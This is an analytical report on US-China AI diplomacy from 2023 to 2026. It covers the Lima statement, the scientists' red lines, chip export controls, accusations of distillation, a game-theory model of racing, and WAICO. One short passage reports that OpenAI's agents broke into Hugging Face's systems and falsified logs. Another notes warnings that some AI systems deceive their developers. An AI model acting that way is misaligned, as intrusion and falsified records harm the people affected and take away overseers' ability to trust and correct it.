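MacCarthy and Schonander argue that Lima was hardly an agreement, because each country had its own reasons to keep humans in charge and would have done so whatever the other did. The diplomats had only to negotiate when and where to announce it. They think this makes Lima a good model for later understandings, since neither country has to trust the other. The model is sensible for measures that both governments already want, but it would not help with a limit that one would accept only if the other did too, such as a ceiling on training runs.

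At the same meeting, Xi objected to the American technology restrictions and Biden defended them, as their officials had done in Geneva. The presidents still agreed on a narrow statement that required neither to give anything up. Asked whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the agreement, Sullivan replied, "No, obviously not." In mid-2026 Asia Society still counted the Lima statement as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two governments.

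### The scientists' red lines

Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety went much further than the officials. Yao is a regular participant, as are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, and Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist. At Ditchley Park in October 2023, besides calling for compulsory registration, the scientists asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

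In Beijing in March 2024 they set out five red lines:

- An AI system should not be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.
- It should not take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence.
- It should not substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or to break the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- It should not be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm.
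- It should not be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross any of the other lines.

The last line makes the others easier to enforce, because a model that can fool its testers could hide that it had become dangerous. Most of the lines concern what a system *can* do, so a regulator would need to test a model before it caused any harm.

The wording is open to dispute. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026 and falsified logs, they seemed to cross the fourth and fifth lines. But the scientists did not say who would decide whether the losses were serious or the deception consistent. The first line also has a large exception, since a company can explicitly approve the use of its models to help build their successors.

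The next two statements dealt more with how governments could enforce such limits. In Venice in September 2024, the scientists proposed that countries agree on how to prepare for AI emergencies, that developers demonstrate the safety of their most capable models, and that governments fund independent research into verification. In Shanghai in July 2025, they warned that some systems were already showing signs of deceiving their developers. They asked developers to give assurances of safety before release and governments to set red lines that outsiders could verify. The demand for verifiable red lines is harder to meet than the one they made in Beijing, because it requires measurements that rival governments would both accept.

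### Did anyone in government listen?

Several think tanks and institutes also held their own talks. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held a dialogue on AI and national security since about 2019. During the week of the Geneva talks, American and Chinese experts with close government ties met in Thailand. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes their exchange as deeper than the official one. Another group met by video in August 2024. According to CPIFA's *The Second Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully* (2024), the participants included Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary.

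The organisers believe this work matters. R. David Edelman, who used to work in government and takes part in the Tsinghua dialogue, said on the Brookings podcast that officials have no time for 100-hour discussions or 50-page studies and rely on outsiders for ideas. Governments can then adopt an idea or deny any connection with it. Deniability makes it easier to talk freely, but it also makes influence very hard to trace, because an official who takes an idea from such a meeting has no reason to say where it came from.

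The most suggestive case of unofficial influence is that of Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, who spoke to Xi in 2023 about the need for high-level cooperation on AI risks. Xi and Biden agreed later that year to hold official talks. But Biden's officials also wanted those talks, and the order of events does not show that Kissinger changed Xi's mind.

The spread of the term "red lines" may be another sign of influence. Siddiqui and colleagues note that a Chinese state think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, renamed part of its AI safety benchmark "bottom lines/red lines" during 2024. The scientists may have inspired the change, but Chinese officials often use the phrase on subjects other than AI. The foreign ministry's account of the Lima meeting, for example, refers to four red lines, on subjects such as Taiwan and China's political system.

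Some of the Chinese scientists advise the government, so they could present their ideas to officials, but it is harder to find evidence that those ideas led to a decision. Neither government mentioned self-replication or deception in its account of the Geneva talks. The one point Biden and Xi agreed on, human control of nuclear decisions, was not among the Beijing red lines.

Xiao Qian (2026), who represents Tsinghua in the dialogue with Brookings, reaches a similar conclusion in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. She writes that experts are already discussing many of the technical questions and that the main obstacles are "less technical than political". She also says that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet. So unofficial talks have probably given both governments ideas they could use, but there is little evidence that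 the talks led either government to use them.

### What 44 documents have in common

Siddiqui and colleagues tried to identify subjects on which the two countries already agree, which diplomats planning another round of talks would want to know. They compared what each country's government and companies had written, mostly for domestic readers. They left out think-tank reports and international declarations, in which governments tend to be polite.

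In April 2024, the researchers collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, mostly from 2023 or later. These included regulations, technical standards, company white papers and the reports that developers publish with new models. They picked out 430 passages, 241 from China and 189 from the United States, and labelled each with the risks and governance methods it discussed, using a list adapted from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. A passage could have several labels.

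Two authors then independently graded how closely the countries agreed on each subject. "Strong" meant that most or all of the material matched, "moderate" that there was some overlap but important differences, and "weak" that most of the evidence pointed in different directions. When their grades differed, they discussed them until they agreed.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
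| Strong | Too little transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; consulting outside groups |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; decisions nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | New rules and institutions; technical measures such as watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing or registration |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on data and compute; liability; pilot schemes |

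The overlap was at least moderate on every risk except privacy, but there was less agreement about what to do. Compute controls, the basis of many proposals for an AI treaty, are in one of the categories with the least agreement.

"Dangerous capabilities", the risk that matters most for security talks, combines several different problems, so its moderate grade hides differences among them. The overlap was fairly strong on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but even there the two countries approached the risk differently. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI focused on how much more an AI system would help someone build a weapon than the internet already does. The Chinese benchmark put hazardous chemicals under illegal content, with gambling and pornography. A Chinese standards committee mentioned chemical and biological weapons in one draft of its rules for generative AI but removed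 the reference from a later one.

The researchers found much more discussion of persuasion, and of systems that replicate themselves or evade human control, in the American documents. If they had graded loss of control separately, they might well have found weak overlap on it.

Registration is a similar case. Biden's order required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a total that 10,000 H100 chips running at full capacity would take about 116 days to reach. China requires companies to register services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, however much compute they used. The American register would therefore have listed the most powerful models, while the Chinese one would have listed the most politically sensitive.

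Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that government talks focus on testing models for dangerous capabilities and keeping stolen model weights away from terrorists and other non-state groups. Standards bodies could discuss the reliability of commercial products, and unofficial groups could compare compute thresholds and registration systems. The advice is reasonable, though the lead author works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises the scientists' dialogues and so has an interest in holding more of them.

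The method has weaknesses, most of which the authors acknowledge. They did not calculate a formal measure of agreement between the people doing the coding. Researchers often report how far agreement exceeds chance, because two people choosing at random among three grades would agree a third of the time. Without that figure, readers cannot tell how many grades were close calls. The sources were also uneven. The Chinese set included 13 company documents and the American set three, while 161 of the 189 American passages came from nine executive branch documents, above all Biden's order.

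Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The next month, Vice-President JD Vance told the Paris summit that the AI future would "not be won by hand-wringing about safety". The authors expect American policy on chip controls and technical standards to stay broadly the same from one president to the next, as it did between Trump's first term and Biden's. But their proposal to compare compute thresholds had lost its main American example, because the 10²⁶ reporting rule depended on the revoked order.

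## Chip controls, copied models and the fear of falling behind, 2022–2026

By December 2026, the technology restrictions that Xi and Biden had argued over in Lima had expanded, and Washington had accused China's leading AI developers of copying American models. These disputes make a safety agreement harder to reach, because a government that fears falling behind will judge any proposed limit partly by how it would affect its rival.

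### What the chip controls are for

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export the most powerful AI chips to China, along with the equipment to make them. Asia Times (2026) traces the policy back to 2019, when Washington stopped the Dutch company ASML from selling China its most advanced chipmaking machines. Nvidia responded to the 2022 rules with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. Chinese companies could buy it legally until the department rewrote the limits a year later.

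American officials have defended the controls on the narrow ground that China's armed forces could use the chips, and on the broader ground that the United States should keep its lead. Shortly before the first rules came out, Jake Sullivan said that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips. Officials were still giving both reasons in November 2026. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, presented its latest rule as a way to stop threats to national security. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said in Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race".

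Chinese officials do not believe the security argument. In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), a Foreign Ministry spokesman accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security to hold back China's high-tech industries. The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). In July, a Global Times commentary quoted by Asia Times argued that Washington no longer expected to eliminate China as a competitor and was trying to keep its advantage for as long as possible. Sullivan had said something similar four years earlier.

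### The H200 sales

In December 2025 Trump announced a large exception to the chip controls. Under an agreement with Xi, Nvidia could sell China its H200 chip, and the US government would take 25 per cent of the sales. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) put the H200 about 18 months behind Nvidia's best products. In January the Commerce Department, which had normally refused such exports, began to judge applications case by case. The conditions listed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) include a cap on shipments to China at half the number sold to American customers and a check of the chips by an independent tester in the United States.

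By May, Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each, but they held back on Beijing's advice, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026). Beijing wanted to help Chinese chipmakers, and it reportedly also worried about hidden vulnerabilities, since the chips had to pass through the United States for Washington to collect its share. In July, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that a "very small quantity" had arrived. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the first deliveries under Chinese import licences, which went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

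Sales picked up in the autumn. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips in the three months to late October, while about 600,000 H200s remained in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. On 17 November the company said it was no longer shipping H200s to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia did not explain why.

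Neither government's actions have fully matched its stated position. Washington called advanced chips a security risk, then agreed to allow some sales to China in return for a share of the proceeds. According to a congressional committee cited in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026), Washington approved the sale of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies in about six months. The committee also heard that Alibaba and ByteDance had suggested changes to the conditions of sale. Beijing called the controls coercion but kept out hundreds of thousands of chips that Washington was willing to let Chinese companies buy.

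Chinese leaders apparently care more about building their own chip industry than about buying Nvidia's older products. An offer to relax the controls may therefore be worth less in a negotiation than Chinese complaints suggest, unless it covers the newest chips.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes this to a gap in the October 2023 rules, which banned exporting chips to third countries if they were meant "for an entity" based in China, but did not say whether renting out their computing power counted. Companies then built data centres full of Nvidia chips across South-East Asia. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now maintains that the rentals were always illegal.

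The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is explicit. As National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, it requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre in the world that gives a company headquartered in China access to more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold comes to:

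12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

A cluster of 760 H100s is small by the standards of frontier AI. It would need more than three and a half years to do the work that 10,000 H100s can do in 100 days. The rule will therefore affect many Chinese companies that are far from the frontier, which makes it harder to present as a precaution against only the most dangerous systems.

Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, although Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exclusion for qualifying buyers with American headquarters. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some data centres already serving Chinese customers must get permission by 17 February 2027 to keep doing so.

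The rule could slow some Chinese developers considerably. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, rents most of its computing power and prefers foreign providers. If it lost all access to foreign computing power, the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more, a person familiar with its operations told Reuters (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). Other companies are less exposed. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to train models on its chips, consultant Paul Triolo told VOA. He expects it to become clear in 2027 whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

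Congress may go further. In early December, its leaders agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence package, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. One would impose a ban of at least 18 months on selling China chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200. Another would require advanced chips sent abroad to be trackable, and the third would restrict chipmaking tools. That same week, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath that some of the company's chips had ended up in China despite the controls.

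The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion article, points out that a future president could not trade away controls that Congress had written into law. That would please those who thought Trump got too little in return for allowing H200 sales, but it would also remove one of the few things a president could offer Beijing in return for accepting limits on AI. According to the article, the best argument against the controls still holds, namely that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected home market in which to improve.

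### DeepSeek and the copying dispute

Much of the current American anxiety dates from January 2025, when DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company, released a model called R1. It was about as good at mathematics and programming as the best model OpenAI had released, and anyone could download it. On 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value because investors suspected that developers might need far fewer chips than expected.

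The most startling number was a price. DeepSeek had put the cost of training V3, the model on which it built R1, at under $6 million. It had used 2.788 million hours of H800 time and assumed a rent of $2 an hour:

2,788,000 hours × $2 = $5,576,000

DeepSeek made clear that this figure covered only the final training run and left out earlier research and experiments, but many people quoted it as the cost of the whole project. The episode also provides little evidence about whether chip controls work. DeepSeek used H800s, which Chinese companies could buy legally for most of 2023, so V3 did not show what a Chinese developer could do without American chips.

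American officials now have another explanation for the low price, which is *distillation*. A developer asks a stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and Just Security describes the technique as well established and often legitimate. The dispute is about doing it to a competitor's model without permission.

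In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Chinese laboratories had generated 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare. A White House memo followed in April, and Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that the memo could complicate Trump's coming visit to Beijing. On 8 September, two weeks before Xi was due in Washington, the NSA, the FBI and CISA published a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (Z.AI).

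In the advisory, the agencies accuse the six companies of making distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the companies allegedly extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, from American models including Claude, GPT and Gemini. They allegedly bought access through resellers that hid where the requests came from, and spread the requests over many accounts to stay under usage limits. The agencies also argue that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure left out the true cost of data obtained this way. They advise American companies to give suspected distillers less useful answers, or to switch them to weaker models without telling them.

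The agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew. *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026) reports that a spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the accusations a "deliberate attack" on China's AI industry. In October Washington ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products and imposed sanctions over the alleged theft of trade secrets. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), China's Commerce Ministry replied that the companies owed their progress to basic research and sustained investment. It also urged Washington to make good use of the two governments' AI dialogue. Moonshot had earlier denied that distillation explained the performance of its Kimi K3 model and credited changes to the architecture.

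The Chinese statements are general and do not address the networks of accounts. But the strongest American evidence is in the companies' own records, which outsiders cannot check, and a count of exchanges does not show how much a model learned from them. The best independent sign that distillation matters is a Reuters report that better safeguards against it had helped delay Zhipu's next flagship model and had also slowed Moonshot. That report relies on anonymous sources, though, and Moonshot's claim about its architecture could also be true, since a developer can improve a design and copy answers at the same time.

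The copying dispute may also hinder safety work. In a joint test of an American model, Chinese scientists would have to ask it many questions and record the answers, which an American company would find hard to distinguish from distillation.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Researchers disagree about the gap between American and Chinese models mainly because they measure different things. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, then measures how long Chinese models take to match a score an American model has already reached. In January 2026 it put the average delay since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14.

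Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 made the gap look much smaller. It used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see two anonymous answers to the same question and vote for the better one. In January 2024 the best American model's rating was 9.3 per cent higher than the best Chinese model's. By February 2025 the difference was 1.7 per cent. But these percentages mean little by themselves, because the ratings work like those in chess and have no natural zero. The difference in points is more informative. On a rating of about 1,400, 1.7 per cent is 24 points, which gives the American model an expected share of the votes of:

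1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−24/400)) ≈ 0.53

So voters could barely tell the two models apart. The models may still have differed in capability, because most people ask chatbots fairly easy questions, such as requests for a recipe, that may not reveal differences that matter a great deal in a long programming job.

In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's testing centre, reported results on harder tasks. The best American model it tested solved over 20 per cent more software and hacking problems than DeepSeek's best. Some of the tests were private, which makes it harder for developers to train for them. CAISI belongs to the department that runs the chip controls, so the US government has a stake in the result, but Epoch AI also finds a lasting gap.

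All three figures predate Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026, and none covers models that companies have not released. More recent estimates are broadly similar. In May 2026, CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* measured the American lead in months, and later estimates put it at three to nine months. Some Chinese experts also accept that there is a gap. In Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026), the telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang said it "could persist for quite some time", mostly because of the cost of large training clusters.

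### A race with two players

A simple game helps show when fear of falling behind would prevent an agreement. In it, two countries each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to restrain their AI development or race. The payoffs below are invented. The first number in each cell is country A's payoff and the second is country B's.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
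| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both countries do best if both restrain. But restraint is risky, because a country that restrains alone gets nothing. Let *p* be the probability, in A's view, that B will restrain. A can then expect:

- from restraint: 4*p*
- from racing: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Restraint is better for A when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, or when *p* is above 2/3. If A thinks B is only 50% likely to hold back, A will race, even though it would prefer that both hold back. B faces the same calculation. In this version the problem is trust, so talks could help, as could anything else that makes each country more confident in the other.

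If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner would gain a lasting military advantage, the expected value of racing becomes 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. Holding back is worth 4*p*, which would exceed that only if *p* were above 2, and a probability can't be above 1. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 each when they could have had 4. Trust no longer helps, because a country would race even if it were certain that the other would hold back.

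Detection can change this. Say that a country which cheats on a compliant partner gets caught with probability *d*, and that the agreement then collapses and both end up with 2. The cheat can expect:

2*d* + 5(1 − *d*) = 5 − 3*d*

The payoff for compliance is 4, so cheating stops being worthwhile once *d* is above 1/3. An inspection system that missed more than half of all violations could still deter cheating.

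That result assumes that each country is already sure the other will comply. If it has doubts, it needs better detection. The victim of a cheat now gets 2 if the cheat is caught and 0 otherwise, so it can expect 2*d*. With this included, restraint is the better choice when:

*p* > (2 − 2*d*) ÷ (1 + *d*)

A country has to think its rival at least two-thirds likely to comply when *d* is 1/2, but only about 22 per cent likely when *d* is 0.8. Good detection can therefore make up for a lack of trust, which is useful for the US and China because they trust each other so little. Whether anyone could detect violations that reliably in AI is a separate and difficult question.

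The game leaves out a lot. It treats the countries as equals, though the United States is ahead and has more chips. It gives each of them only one decision, though real governments can respond to each other over years. It has no false alarms, which could destroy an agreement that both were keeping. It also assumes that each country would catch the other cheating before the cheat gained an advantage that nobody could reverse. And governments do not make all the decisions, since companies develop the models and may want to race when their governments do not.

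Most of all, nobody knows whether racing alone would be worth 3 or 5, and much of the argument over whether an agreement is possible is about this number. According to Asia Times, Trump has said that whoever wins the race "is probably going to win", which suggests a number at the high end. Someone who expects racing to end in a loss of control would choose a much lower number, because the winner could not control the system either.

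### How much of a lead is enough?

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is about *pacing*, or deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI capabilities grow. Amodei thinks democracies could slow down to some extent even if China does not. But if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, he argues, Chinese projects that have not slowed will overtake them.

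If American developers worked at half speed while Chinese developers kept their pace, an eight-month American lead would shrink by half a month each month and be gone after 16 months. Amodei therefore wants to keep the lead as large as possible, including by maintaining the chip controls, and sees cooperation with China as necessary for pacing AI development worldwide. ABC News reports that China's Foreign Ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Global Times called Amodei's essay a Cold War playbook.

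The arithmetic is correct if Chinese developers would continue at the same speed. But if distillation is the core of their strategy, as the American agencies say, they would have less to copy when American companies slowed down, and their own progress would probably slow too. The American lead would then last longer than 16 months. Chinese companies could still narrow it by copying existing models, but overtaking American companies would be harder. Officials who take the advisory seriously should therefore worry somewhat less about a slowdown, though they seldom draw that conclusion.

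Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI, replied to Amodei in December 2026. On a trip to Washington, she had heard several people say that the United States needed stricter chip controls and measures against distillation to get further ahead and then feel comfortable slowing down. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, none of them had a clear answer. She thinks their implicit answer is that a larger lead is always better. Sullivan's 2022 remark and Amodei's essay both fit her description, since neither specifies how large a lead would be enough.

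Qian argues that the fear survives because people keep finding new reasons for it. When the benchmarks show China behind, they point to other Chinese strengths, and she answers several of these:

- **Electricity.** China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power cannot replace the advanced chips that China lacks.
- **Talent.** Some prominent researchers have gone home, but 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025.
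- **Data.** Chinese makes up only about 1.1 per cent of the text on the web, so Chinese and American developers train on much the same material. Recent gains have come increasingly from later stages of training, which need specialised data that raw surveillance records cannot easily supply.

She concludes that the problem is more psychological than technical, and that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulation.

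Qian's evidence about Washington is a handful of conversations, and Amodei could fairly answer that his argument depends only on the measured lead, whatever people believe about Chinese power stations. It is also sensible to want a margin, because the estimates vary, companies do not publish everything they have, and a breakthrough could come from either country. But a government that wants a margin for those reasons should be able to say roughly how large it needs to be. Nobody Qian spoke to could, and until somebody does, a wider lead gives no assurance that the United States would use it to slow down.

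Widening the lead may make a slowdown by democracies alone a little safer, but it may also make a joint slowdown with China less likely, a drawback that Amodei's calculation omits. Beijing cites the measures that would give American companies more room to slow down as proof that Washington wants to hold China back. How much this reduces the chance of a joint slowdown is uncertain, since Beijing agreed to talks in 2023 and again in 2026 with chip controls in force.

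Others doubt that the two countries are in the same race. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, said in June that China's advantage "was never about building the largest model". He thinks it lies in having more factories and industries that can use AI, and that most of the profit will go to the firms that install the technology. ABC News similarly contrasts American companies that pursue the most advanced models with a Chinese strategy of spreading cheap open models around the world.

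If Chinese leaders share Zhu's view, they would give up less by accepting a limit on the most capable models than Americans tend to assume, and racing alone would be worth closer to 3 than to 5. But that view may be a response to China's shortage of advanced chips, which gives the country good reason to say that the largest models do not matter. Chinese companies are still interested in building them. Zhipu's delayed flagship would have about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model it released in November, and Moonshot is looking for computing power in Europe to train its own.

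## Competing plans for global AI governance, 2025–2026

Two weeks after the market panic over DeepSeek's R1 model, governments met in Paris for the third of the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park. About 60 signed a declaration on 11 February 2025. China signed and the United States did not, the reverse of what had happened in Seoul nine months earlier. China has since backed the new United Nations bodies on AI and founded its own organisation. The United States has opposed most plans for global rules and offered friendly countries American technology instead.

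### The Paris declaration

The declaration from the 2025 Paris AI summit was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. It covered access for poorer countries, energy use, jobs and the danger of a few companies dominating the market. It mentioned safety, but set no limits and did not take up the testing plan that a smaller group had discussed at Bletchley. China's signature is therefore weak evidence that Beijing would accept rules on frontier models. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a missed opportunity.

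The United States and Britain both refused to sign the text, for nearly opposite reasons. JD Vance, who led the American delegation, warned that excessive regulation could kill a young industry, and told other governments to be wary of cheap technology from authoritarian states. Britain complained that the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

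### Two action plans, three days apart

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. Three days later, Premier Li Qiang presented China's Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The American plan lists more than 90 actions for federal agencies, while the Chinese plan addresses other governments. Pakistan Today's *China to stay committed to deepening global cooperation on AI* (2025) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman who counted 13 "feasible actions" in the Chinese plan and stressed respect for sovereignty. Much of that plan was familiar, as the conference had produced a declaration on development, safety and governance a year earlier, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (2026).

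| Subject | American plan | Chinese plan |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Keep the United States dominant in AI | Make AI a public good that all countries can use |
| Regulation | Remove rules that slow developers down | Manage systems according to their level of risk |
| Open models | Promote American ones, partly for influence abroad | Build open-source communities across borders |
| Infrastructure | Speed up permits for data centres and power supply | Help developing countries build computing power and clean energy |
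| Chips | Enforce export controls more strictly, including checks on where chips are | Keep technology and supply chains open |
| Dangerous capabilities | Have CAISI test models for cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks; screen orders for synthetic DNA | Build systems for risk assessment and testing; share information on threats |
| Other countries | Sell allies complete packages of American chips, models and software | Offer training and technology, especially to poorer countries |
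| International bodies | Resist burdensome rules and Chinese influence | Support the UN's scientific panel and dialogue |

The two plans are closest on testing, though the American plan is more specific because it names the responsible agency and the weapons of concern. Both plans also call for sharing information about threats, but the American plan would share it among the country's own agencies and companies, while the Chinese plan would share it across borders. American officials could agree to share this information a little more widely without giving up anything else in their plan.

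The United States and China have no easy step toward agreement on chips or international bodies. The Israeli security institute INSS (2026) describes two attempts to build a bloc, an American one based on control of key technologies and a Chinese one based on access, training and multilateral institutions. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of countries including Japan, South Korea and Britain that cooperate on minerals, chips and data centres. Around the same time, Beijing was recruiting members for WAICO, which Li had proposed in the speech that introduced the Chinese plan.

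### What China asks of its own developers

Beijing's proposals for global AI governance would be more convincing if Chinese companies already had to follow similar requirements. So far, they face detailed rules on content but mostly voluntary guidance on frontier risks.

CnAISDA, which China launched at the Paris summit, gives foreign scientists a Chinese organization to talk to. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes its creation as a pivotal moment but predicts that it will face substantial challenges at home. CnAISDA is not a regulator and cannot order a Chinese company to delay a model, so a foreign government that reached an understanding with it would still need a Chinese ministry to enforce that understanding.

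The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, is closer to policy. It sorts risks into those from the technology itself, those from its use, and wider effects on society. It also suggests grading AI systems by where people use them, how capable they are and how many people they reach. Capability is an important addition to China's earlier rules because a very powerful model could now count as high-risk even if few people had access to it. But the framework is guidance and carries no penalties. It matters in practice mainly because the committee behind it also writes technical standards, which regulators can later make compulsory.

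A law could go further, but China has been promising one for years. The State Council included a draft AI law in its work plans for 2023 and 2024 but not 2025. Legislators instead amended the Cybersecurity Law, adding a short article on AI that took effect in January 2026 and calls for ethical rules and closer monitoring of risks. In November 2026, the economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of a system. If those standards covered training and use inside a company, they would apply to unreleased models, which the 2023 measures do not cover.

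Veronika Blablová, a contributor to CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), mentions studies in which the safeguards of some leading Chinese models were easier to bypass, or "jailbreak", than those of comparable Western models. However, the US government is not in a strong position to complain about Chinese law, because Congress has passed no statute on frontier AI safety and the testing that Trump ordered in June 2026 is voluntary.

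### WAICO's members and powers

Representatives of 29 countries, including China, signed the agreement founding WAICO on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Asia Times reported 28 members because it counted only China's partners.

The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* lists eight more countries that signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. This brought the total to 37. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, written for European standards bodies, names all 37. By November there were 38, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*.

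Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kenya were among WAICO's founders. The Business Times' *Waico* notes that the United States, the rest of the G7 and the entire European Union stayed out. Only four of the 29 parties to the Bletchley Declaration (Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya) are among WAICO's first 37 members. Some countries that Beijing might have hoped for are missing, including India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, which belong with China to the BRICS group of emerging economies, and Thailand, whose prime minister spoke at the conference the day after the signing.

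Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through the founding agreement article by article. It confines WAICO to civilian AI, so the organisation cannot deal with nuclear warning systems or autonomous weapons. Its functions are to:

- match members that need AI technology with members that can supply it;
- help members train people and build up their AI capacity;
- coordinate strategies, governance rules and technical standards;
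- support joint research and open-source development;
- promote global governance in line with the UN's work;
- cooperate with other international organisations.

None of these involves inspecting a developer, licensing a model or punishing a member. Magliveras thinks WAICO might eventually adopt binding principles without a new treaty. That seems optimistic, because WAICO's job is to align, coordinate and share, and a government that disliked a rule could leave with a year's notice.

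A Council takes the decisions, by consensus if possible. If consensus fails, a proposal needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, and two-thirds of all members must be present. With 38 full members, the minimum would be:

- quorum: 38 × 2/3 = 25.3, so 26 members
- majority: 26 × 2/3 = 17.3, so 18 votes

Eighteen countries could therefore decide for all 38 members, or fewer than 18 if some of those present abstained. (Magliveras puts the figure for the original 29 members at 13, but rounding up at each step gives 14.) China has no veto under this rule, but it hosts the headquarters, in Shanghai, and has much of the technology that other members want.

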